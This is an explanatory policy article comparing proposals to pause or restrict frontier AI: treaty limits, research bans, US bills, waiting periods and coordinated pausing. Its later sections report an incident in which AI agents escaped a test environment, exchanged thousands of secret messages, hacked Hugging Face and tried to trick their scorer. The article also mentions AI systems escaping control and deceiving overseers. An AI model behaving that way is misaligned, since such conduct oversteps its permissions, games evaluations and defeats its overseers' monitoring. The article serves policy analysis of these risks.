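- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- methods of training across scattered sites or evading the thresholds
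- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work as long as their government monitors it and makes it available for review. Governments would have to prohibit "banned" work, and members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish such research, or provide chips for it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it does not advance general abilities.

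The research ban covers work that the training limits allow. None of Meta's small experiments for Llama 3 would have needed approval as a training run. But a team that used equally small runs to look for a much more efficient way to train language models would break the ban from its first experiment. The whitelist would also prevent anyone from using the new method in an approved run above 10^22 FLOP. The ban would apply to research done by AI systems too, so a company could run an existing model but could not use it to carry out banned research. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026 with the limits unchanged, describes the checks on chips as covering both prohibited training and prohibited research.

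The article does not make clear where restricted research begins. It attaches no numbers to "significantly" and "dramatically", and its coverage of better ways to run a finished model is especially unclear. The first item on the list mentions only methods for training, and the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave the parameters unchanged. Yet the commentary on the draft says the ban must cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes an old model much more capable might therefore comply with the text alone but not with the ban as the commentary describes it.

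The technical body would settle such questions, though either great power could veto its decisions. It would have wide discretion because it could also redefine the categories as conditions change. Later papers have not defined the boundary more precisely. Barnett does not specify the exact scope of the restrictions, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, takes no position on which research to restrict. The ban is meant to stay narrow, but MIRI wrote in its announcement that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities".

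Many readers will object to a ban on research, especially one with a boundary this vague, and Scher and colleagues agree that it is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it because capabilities come from both computation and algorithms, so a limit on one lets progress continue through the other. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster to a third of its size each year to maintain the same protection, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers in about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

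Progress may be faster than that. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the top of that range the permitted cluster would fall below a single H100 within one year. A single discovery, the transformer design used in nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, roughly two years' progress at the slower rate. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so little computation that the thresholds never apply to it.

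This is a good answer to anyone who wants a long halt based on computation, because such a halt gets weaker every year unless it also limits research. It is less persuasive for a six-month pause, because the threshold would weaken only modestly in that time at the slower rates of algorithmic progress. Barnett makes a similar distinction and thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions.

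### Higher caps on training and speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the computation used to train an AI system at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running it at 10^20 FLOP per second. His training cap is 1,000 times MIRI's and ten times the 10^26 FLOP that Grok-3 was the first model to pass. A cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 would need nearly five years to reach the training cap.

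The second cap has no equivalent in MIRI's draft. The formula for inference converts it into an output speed:

Tokens per second = FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Under the cap, the example model with 100 billion parameters could process 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11), or 500 million, tokens per second. Llama 3.1 405B could process about 120 million and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about a billion. Long texts would lower these figures. Altman once reported 100 billion tokens a day for all of OpenAI, or about 1.2 million per second. At the cap, the example model would process that day's output in a little over three minutes.

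It takes about 100,000 H100s at top speed to perform 10^20 FLOP per second, so no ordinary conversation or long-running task comes near the cap. The cap could restrict an enormous number of copies working together, depending on what counts as one system. If regulators measured each copy separately, the cap would hardly ever apply. If they added up every copy of a model that a company runs, it could limit the company's whole service, including millions of unrelated conversations. The most natural reading for Aguirre's purpose is to count copies together when they cooperate on a task.

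Hardware big enough to reach the training cap in a few months is also roughly the hardware that could break the speed cap. A machine running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would take 116 days to reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP, about the length of a large training run.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP may be too high. He does not ban algorithmic research, so a developer that stayed at the cap would still triple its effective compute each year, even at the slower rate of progress. If MIRI is right that the danger might begin not far above 10^24, his cap would allow several times the computation needed to train a superintelligence. Aguirre treats the caps as one of several barriers. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would require licences and safety guarantees for them. Those rules depend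 on a system's capabilities, so they could apply to one trained with much less computation. But liability makes a dangerous project expensive without forbidding it, and licensing works only if somebody recognises the capability in time.

### Bans on named capabilities

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the London campaign organisation ControlAI, bases its rules on capabilities and conduct. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" systems, whose capabilities developers cannot reliably predict and limit. It would also restrict how generally intelligent AI may become. Licences based on computation would support this limit, because ControlAI regards computation as a usable proxy for intelligence until researchers can measure intelligence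 better.

The ban on AI that improves AI covers a practice that was already routine in 2024. Read literally, it would forbid Meta to use Llama 2 to select training data for Llama 3, or to use its largest model to improve the smaller ones. It would also cover much distillation, and perhaps the use of AI coding assistants by people who build AI. None of these needs a large training run. ControlAI draws the line here because it thinks AI systems that improve one another could advance faster than people can follow. That concern is much stronger for thousands of agents running their own experiments than for a program that sorts web pages. A workable law would need to separate the two, as the lawsuit of November 2026 tried to do with the word "autonomously".

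MIRI's objection to capability limits applies here too, because a ban on systems that can escape would take effect only once someone had trained one. ControlAI's rule on unbounded systems solves this problem in principle by forbidding developers to build a model unless they can show in advance that it will stay within known limits. But on a strict reading, the rule would stop nearly all new general-purpose models, at any size.

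*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay from a policy exercise run by Apart Research, examined how the plan's treaty might work in China and concluded that it would probably struggle there because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state functions. A ban on named capabilities is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a foreign inspector can count the chips in a data centre but has to rely much more on local officials and developers to learn whether a model there could escape or was helping to design its successor.

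## What would proposed US legislation stop?

Congress could restrict American companies without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to do so, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. It combines a limit on capabilities, like FLI's, with a limit on computation, like PauseAI's. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

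The Act has three layers, each of which has its own trigger and covers different activities. It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", an ability that could lead to superintelligence. Finally, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules.

| | Superintelligence | Systems with a precursor trait | Advanced systems |
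|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Any one of six listed traits | Training took 10^25 operations or more |
| Developing | Banned | Banned | Paused, then allowed with a charter |
| Possessing | Banned in effect | Banned | Not part of the pause |
| Funding | Banned in effect | Banned | Not part of the pause |
| Internal use | Banned | Banned | Apparently allowed |
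| Public release | Banned | Banned | Needs approval once the department has set rules |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, describes the first layer as a ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. The second layer is broader. Del Schlangen reports in a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, and that deployment includes internal use. A superintelligence would almost certainly have at least one of these traits, so the bans on possession and funding would also apply to it.

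### How capable is a superintelligence?

The sponsors appear to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. The early summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks. The introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Two other reports from the day of introduction also use "exceeds": *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) and *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

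The difference matters because "match" would have extended the permanent ban to AGI, as Stop AI wants, and might even have covered a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence. The sponsors may never have intended the ban to cover AGI, since their press release that day described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence".

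The early summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superintelligent capabilities. Under that wording, a developer would have to consider what others could turn its model into with some fine-tuning or better tools. This would be especially hard for anyone who publishes an open-weight model. None of the three reports on the introduced bill mentions easy modification. If the sponsors removed that wording, the permanent ban would apply to such a system only after someone had modified it to exhibit those capabilities.

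Even without "match", the Act's definition is easier to meet than FLI's. A system that outperformed people at two thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would satisfy "most" but fall well short of FLI's "essentially all". Whether a system meets the Act's definition also depends on which people it is compared with. Current models may already outperform a typical adult at most written tasks, but beating the leading specialist in each field is much harder. If a court used the typical adult as the standard, a ban meant for future technology could apply to some current products.

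The alternative test covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets either one. MIRI falls back on its training limits, whereas Sanders and Casar ban abilities they expect to appear earlier.

### Do today's models have the forbidden traits?

According to Schlangen, the Act defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. One trait is enough,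 regardless of how much computation was used to train the system, so a small model could be illegal even if its training took far less than 10^25 FLOP.

Schlangen objects that this would outlaw the models that leading companies develop today, and cites the sponsors' own statements as evidence. In the press release for the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two abilities that are on their list.

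The sponsors' earlier announcement also supports the objection. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. The office also described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanging tens of thousands of secret messages as they worked around the company's restrictions, which arguably involved deception. It said people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and concluded that AI could help develop bioweapons. The sponsors have therefore publicly connected current AI with at least four of the traits.

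Political statements do not determine how a court would interpret a law. The hacking trait is the easiest to match to a documented event, while research automation is more debatable. Schlangen argues that "automate" needs no adverb, so a system that automates any research would qualify. But the sponsors would probably not have needed to add "greatly accelerate" if a little automation were enough. A court might therefore read "automate" as automating the whole research process, which current models do not do. "Greatly accelerate" would still be a problem for developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court would have to judge whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

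"Deceive humans" could cover even more, because almost any chatbot, including small models that run on a laptop, can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. The sponsors presumably meant systems that mislead the people supervising them. Limiting the definition to deceiving a developer, evaluator or regulator about what the system is doing would cover the July incident but exclude a chatbot that plays a villain in a story.

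The ability to modify one's own functions is similarly unclear. An AI agent that edits the instruction file it reads at the start of each task changes how it will behave, but not its parameters. A narrower reading would require the system to retrain itself or rewrite the software that runs it. Stan describes this trait as a warning sign, but Roll Call and Schlangen report that systems with precursor traits would be prohibited.

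The rest of the Act suggests that its sponsors do not mean to ban every leading model. Companies could apply to the new department for charters to build and sell advanced AI, and a charter would have little point if every advanced system were illegal. The early summary also says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. That implies that a company could keep a model while fixing it, but a ban on possession would make the model illegal in the meantime unless the law allowed time for repairs. Repairs usually require further training, so the company would need permission for that too.

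Whether safety training is enough may depend on how a ban is worded. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but such a model may still be able to help design a weapon if someone gets past the refusals. A ban based on "capacity" would probably cover that model, while a ban based on what a system does in normal use might not. A capacity-based ban therefore gives developers a reason to remove the knowledge itself, for example by leaving some data out of pre-training. Removing the ability to automate AI research would be very difficult, because a model that writes good code and runs experiments for a chemist can usually do so for an AI developer.

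The penalties make the vague wording more important. Schlangen notes that criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer who expected a training run to produce a forbidden trait could therefore be prosecuted even without intending that result. The recklessness standard partly solves the problem that nobody knows in advance what a run will produce, because courts would judge developers on the risks they knew about. It could also discourage internal tests and forecasts, since a written warning from a company's own staff would be evidence against it. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or ends its right to do business.

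### The pause on advanced systems

The third layer most closely resembles the earlier pause demands. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU and PauseAI use the same number, which is ten times MIRI's limit for a new model. The bill S. 2938 uses 10^26, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation. Llama 3.1 405B is advanced under the Sanders-Casar definition but not under S. 2938.

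A developer could still train quite a capable model during the pause. A cluster like Meta's would take about 18 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the chip time would cost roughly $10 million to $21 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the pre-training total, before the model reaches the threshold. Post-training at Heim and Koessler's 1% would keep the model below the threshold, but 4% would make it advanced, so its status could depend on whether regulators count the two stages together.

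The phrase "trained on 10^25 or more operations" covers all of a system's past training, so a hospital that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on its own records would produce another advanced system. Read literally, the pause would stop that work, however little computation it needs. Sanders said in the announcement that the aim was to pause "the development of increasingly powerful AI". Under that narrower reading, the hospital could go ahead, and so could a company that trained its model to be safer without making it more capable.

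Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is correct, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A program that reads X-rays takes far less compute to train than the third layer's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and so do most university projects and many commercial language models. But the precursor ban has no such threshold, so a small model that could help a chemist design medicines might still be illegal if it could also help design a chemical weapon.

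The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it would have no fixed length. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. People who wanted a longer pause could delay these steps, while an administration that disliked the pause could appoint leaders quickly and write lenient rules. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and setting up a cabinet department could easily take longer. As algorithms improved, the fixed threshold would allow more capable models.

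The companies have made similar promises, but with conditions. The sponsors' announcement quotes Meta as saying that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Sanders and Casar present the Act as a way to hold companies to these promises. The Act goes further because it would pause every American developer immediately, instead of letting each company judge when its condition was met.

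After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A developer with an approved plan could finish a model and use it internally for months before asking to release it, so the final approval would come late for a danger that arises inside the company. The Act would still cover this period, because the department would monitor leading systems at every stage and the precursor ban applies to internal use. But the outcome would depend on whether somebody detected a forbidden trait before the company started using the model.

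Human researchers could keep looking for better algorithms throughout the pause. The Act has no list of banned research like MIRI's, though it would take away the AI systems that could do such research fastest. It also would not bind developers abroad. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory US pause before such an agreement exists.

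Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Act. Those Cappelletti quotes talk about superintelligence, the least disputed of the three layers. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban on its development "a positive change for the foreseeable future". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but did not endorse the ban and asked for something more measured. The Act has not become law. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

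### Narrower bans on self-improvement

Casar has since singled out the first precursor trait, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November he posted "Ban RSI". Days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. He suggested that the restriction should last until "we have better control on the situation". His plan also has a procedural advantage, because the broader Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it anyway.

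When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Casar's answer leaves unclear whether his new bill would prohibit systems that can automate AI research or only prohibit people from using them for that purpose.

The first option would copy the precursor trait. A company could then not keep a model that was good at AI research, even if it used the model only to fix software for banks. Since the necessary skills are general, this bill would be "skinny" in length but would cover many of the same models as the Act. The second option would let the company keep the model and sell it to banks, but forbid its own researchers from putting it in charge of experiments. This is closer to what the plaintiffs in the November 2026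 lawsuit want. The second option would preserve far more of today's AI, but inspectors would need to see how a company organises its research. A developer could also rent its model to another AI company, so the rule would have to cover customers.

A ban on use would also need to specify how much automation is too much. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates how quickly this could matter. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A law against full automation would allow this practice even if the share rose to 90%, while Anthropic would have to change its current practice if the law banned any research without close supervision. Congress could set a maximum share, but companies would have an incentive to redefine tasks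 or add nominal supervisors.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a temporary ban on "recursive AI" as part of the Human Control Over AI Act. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (29 September 2026) describes the ban as one element of a comprehensive plan to regulate the industry. A few days earlier, Khanna had called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. His bill has not become law either.

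Neither Khanna's ban nor Casar's would by itself limit the size of a training run. A company could use 10^27 FLOP to train a new model and release it to the public, as long as people directed the work. Human researchers could also improve algorithms and fine-tune existing models. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop the large training run but would not, on its own, prevent a company from using thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better training methods. The broader Act bans both the large run and this automated research only because it adds the precursor traits to the pause.

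Some legislators want to measure AI self-improvement before they decide whether to ban it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides's office explains in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill would monitor how well the most advanced systems, including unreleased ones, can do AI research on their own. The bill is not a stop demand, but the information it provides would make a later ban much easier to write and enforce.

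### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants to slow the use of AI to build its successors. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

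The waiting period applies to one kind of internal deployment. A company could still finish training the stronger model, and its researchers could keep using older models in their work. If the rule were limited to building the next model, the company could also use the new one for other purposes in the meantime. The wait would give evaluators some time to examine a model before it influences its successor, and would burden the company much less than a ban on possessing the model.

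The wait also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each new model had to wait 90 days, a company could complete at most about four steps a year, even if training took no time. With a 60-day wait, the maximum would be six. The rule would not limit the size of each step, so it would be much weaker if one generation of AI researchers could produce a dramatically better next generation. It could also miss a series of small improvements, each not quite "much stronger" than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

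Amodei's proposed power to block training could stop much more than the wait would, but only if an official decides that a particular run is too risky. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop advanced development first and let it resume only after the government has acted. Under an administration reluctant to regulate AI, Amodei's version might block nothing, while the pause could continue indefinitely. His proposal is still an outline, not a bill.

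### Stops on data centres and running systems

Sanders had already tried to slow AI by restricting data centres. On 25 March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, making it harder for companies to build such data centres there.

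The moratorium has no threshold for training and applies whatever the chips would be used for. A company could not build a data centre to train a new model, run a translation service or test models for safety. The sponsors' reasons help explain its breadth. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez complained of surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The first two come from using AI and the third from the data centres themselves, so a limit on large training runs would address none of them directly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) also cites warnings from industry leaders, including Amodei and Elon Musk, about mass job losses and other catastrophic consequences.

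Existing data centres could continue to do anything that is legal now. A site like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could repeat that training run about five times a year. Companies could also release the resulting models, use them internally and automate their research. The moratorium would do little in its first months to stop a developer that already had enough chips. Its effect would increase over time, because developers could no longer add capacity to meet growing demand. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could get around this by replacing its old chips with faster ones in the same building.

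A company short of computing power would not necessarily cut training first. If OpenAI could not expand, it might limit free accounts or raise prices to keep enough chips for its next model. A rival that earned more from its users might cut training instead. The moratorium leaves that choice to the companies, so it is a poor way to stop a particular dangerous activity.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no further action as of June, and the bill has not become law.

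The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the government power over systems that are already running. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of any system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Nothing would stop automatically, and the company could train a successor unless another law prevented it. But an order to throttle a system would directly limit its inference, which neither the Sanders-Casar pause nor the moratorium would do. Such orders would work best on models that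 run only on the developer's own machines.

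## Would models that already exist stay in use?

A government that stops AI development also has to decide what happens to existing models. It can leave them alone, require approval before developers release more models, forbid developers to use certain models internally, or order models to be withdrawn or destroyed. Several proposals combine these options.

| Treatment of finished models | Proposals that include it |
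|---|---|
| Leave current products in use | FLI's 2023 letter, MIRI's draft agreement, the data centre moratorium, the November 2026 lawsuit |
| Require approval for new releases | PauseAI's proposal, S. 2938, the Sanders-Casar Act (advanced systems) |
| Restrict internal use | The November 2026 lawsuit and Amodei's waiting period (AI research), the Sanders-Casar Act (systems with a precursor trait) |
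| Withdraw or destroy | The Sanders-Casar Act (superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait), the AI Kill Switch Act (shutdown on government order) |

FLI and MIRI would leave current models in use because they worry mainly about more powerful ones, and MIRI also wants to keep the benefits of existing AI. Approval rules focus on when people outside the company first get access to a model. Amodei and the plaintiffs want limits on internal use because an unreleased model can help build its successor.

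The argument for destroying a model instead of just shutting it down is that someone could still steal the file or run it again. Sen. Sanders's office wants the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It also compares the Act's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Governments can also limit who may use a model. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking abilities. Officials can lift such a restriction if the developer improves its safeguards, but a company that has destroyed every copy of a model would have to train it again.

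### Is it enough to control releases?

The requirements in the bill S. 2938 would apply when a system is released. As Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains, nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. Violations would cost $1 million a day. The bill's text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company's use of its own model would not count.

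There are good reasons to draw the line at release. Release gives a model to large numbers of anonymous people, some of whom will try to misuse it, while a company knows its employees and can monitor them. Regulators can easily see when a product goes on sale. A rule limited to releases also lets researchers study a dangerous model and make it safer, which a ban on running it would prevent.

A model can do harm, or speed up AI research, before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release, since the models a company uses for research today shape what it sells later. Internal use can begin long before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that Anthropic made substantial use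 of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before offering it to customers.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports the reply. While the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, AI agents running on these models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and found about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages without permission (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

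Requiring approval for releases would not have prevented this. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so the company would have had no reason to submit it for approval. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available by the time OpenAI published its findings, but a regulator who tested only the public version might have missed the problem and found it fairly safe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the July tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests.

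OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not know how significant those observations were. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, though not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

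The incident is weaker evidence for a ban on internal use. Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" only for systems doing useful work inside a company, so a ban on internal deployment in that sense might not have covered the July agents, which were only taking a test. The agents had also begun to send messages and reach the internet during training in May, before anyone could have put the finished model to work. The Sanders-Casar ban on developing systems with precursor traits would probably have covered the prototype, but only after someone discovered that it could hack, which was the purpose of the tests. A rule about how securely developers must run training and tests would have addressed the cause more directly.

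### How far do current rules reach inside companies?

Kwon and Casper compared the rules that governments had passed or proposed by January 2026. They argue that internal models need attention because companies run them with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

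California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to give the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law defines "extensively", a term that helps determine which internal use counts, and neither gives the state an independent way to check companies' reports. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have had no effect during the days when OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible.

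It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act applies. Kwon and Casper think it probably does when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", and they read the exemption for scientific research narrowly. Pistillo considers the question open. One possible obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, which, if read broadly, would cover tests like OpenAI's.

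These laws require information but don't forbid a company to use its own models. Kwon and Casper doubt that the information will be enough, because outsiders cannot tell which internal systems exist or what they can do. Users and independent researchers soon report problems with a released model, but internal use produces no such reports, so a regulator has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site. A stop demand that forbids automated AI research inside companies would probably need similar inspections.

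Internal models also change continuously. A company has to tell customers when it replaces a product they rely on, but it can fine-tune an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. If a demand exempted existing models, a developer could keep improving one and claim that it was still the same system. Regulators could require companies to register a digital fingerprint of each model's parameters on the day the stop begins. The fingerprint would change if the company trained the model further, but not if it added new tools or ran the model for longer.

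### Models that nobody can recall

Developers cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and those copies are easy to keep. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it at that precision takes at least 11 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities, so people could keep using the model even under one of the strictest plans.

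Users can also remove a model's safety training or add new abilities, and the original developer cannot send them a compulsory update.

The Sanders-Casar ban on possession would deal with this by making anyone who has a copy responsible. If a court found that an open-weight model had a precursor trait, the ban would cover the universities, businesses and hobbyists who had downloaded it, as well as the platforms that host it. Few of them could test whether a model can help design a chemical weapon, so they would depend on the government to publish a list of prohibited models and give them time to switch to others. But a modified copy under a new name might not be on the list.

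Reason objects that the Act would punish people for what a system could do, rather than for harm it has done. That objection is especially strong for someone who downloaded a model legally and uses it to sort invoices. The usual justification for a possession ban is that the object is too dangerous for private hands, even if most owners are responsible. That is plausible for a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but much less so for one that can write a convincing lie.

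A ban would also affect people unequally. Businesses and universities would delete their copies, but a criminal could keep one on a disk, and the law would not bind users outside the United States. A ban could still reduce misuse, because someone who wanted to run thousands of copies would usually need to rent chips, and American cloud companies could refuse to host the model. But some of the people who lost access would be defending against attacks. Hugging Face's security team used open-source models to investigate the July break-in. If those models were able to hack, a ban on models with that ability might have deprived the team of them.

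Governments have far more control over a model before its parameters are published than after. S. 2938 counts publishing them as deployment, so the federal evaluation would apply while the developer still had the only copies. That would not help with models published abroad. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident.

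### Pausing when a model fails a test

Instead of choosing in advance which models to stop, developers could agree to pause when one of them proves dangerous. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked out an early version of this idea in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
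2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

After a failed test, developers would halt training, including fine-tuning, and would not deploy the model or others like it. They would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should stop the research itself. Because nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model, they advised participants not to publish the parameters of their most advanced models.

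The scheme covers cases that demands with a single trigger miss. A release rule alone would let training continue after a bad result, and a training rule alone would leave similar products on sale. But Alaga and Schuett did not settle the hardest definitions, including how dangerous a result must be and when two models are similar. They also mention fine-tuning as one way to make the failed model safer, so the pause on fine-tuning would need an exception for that purpose.

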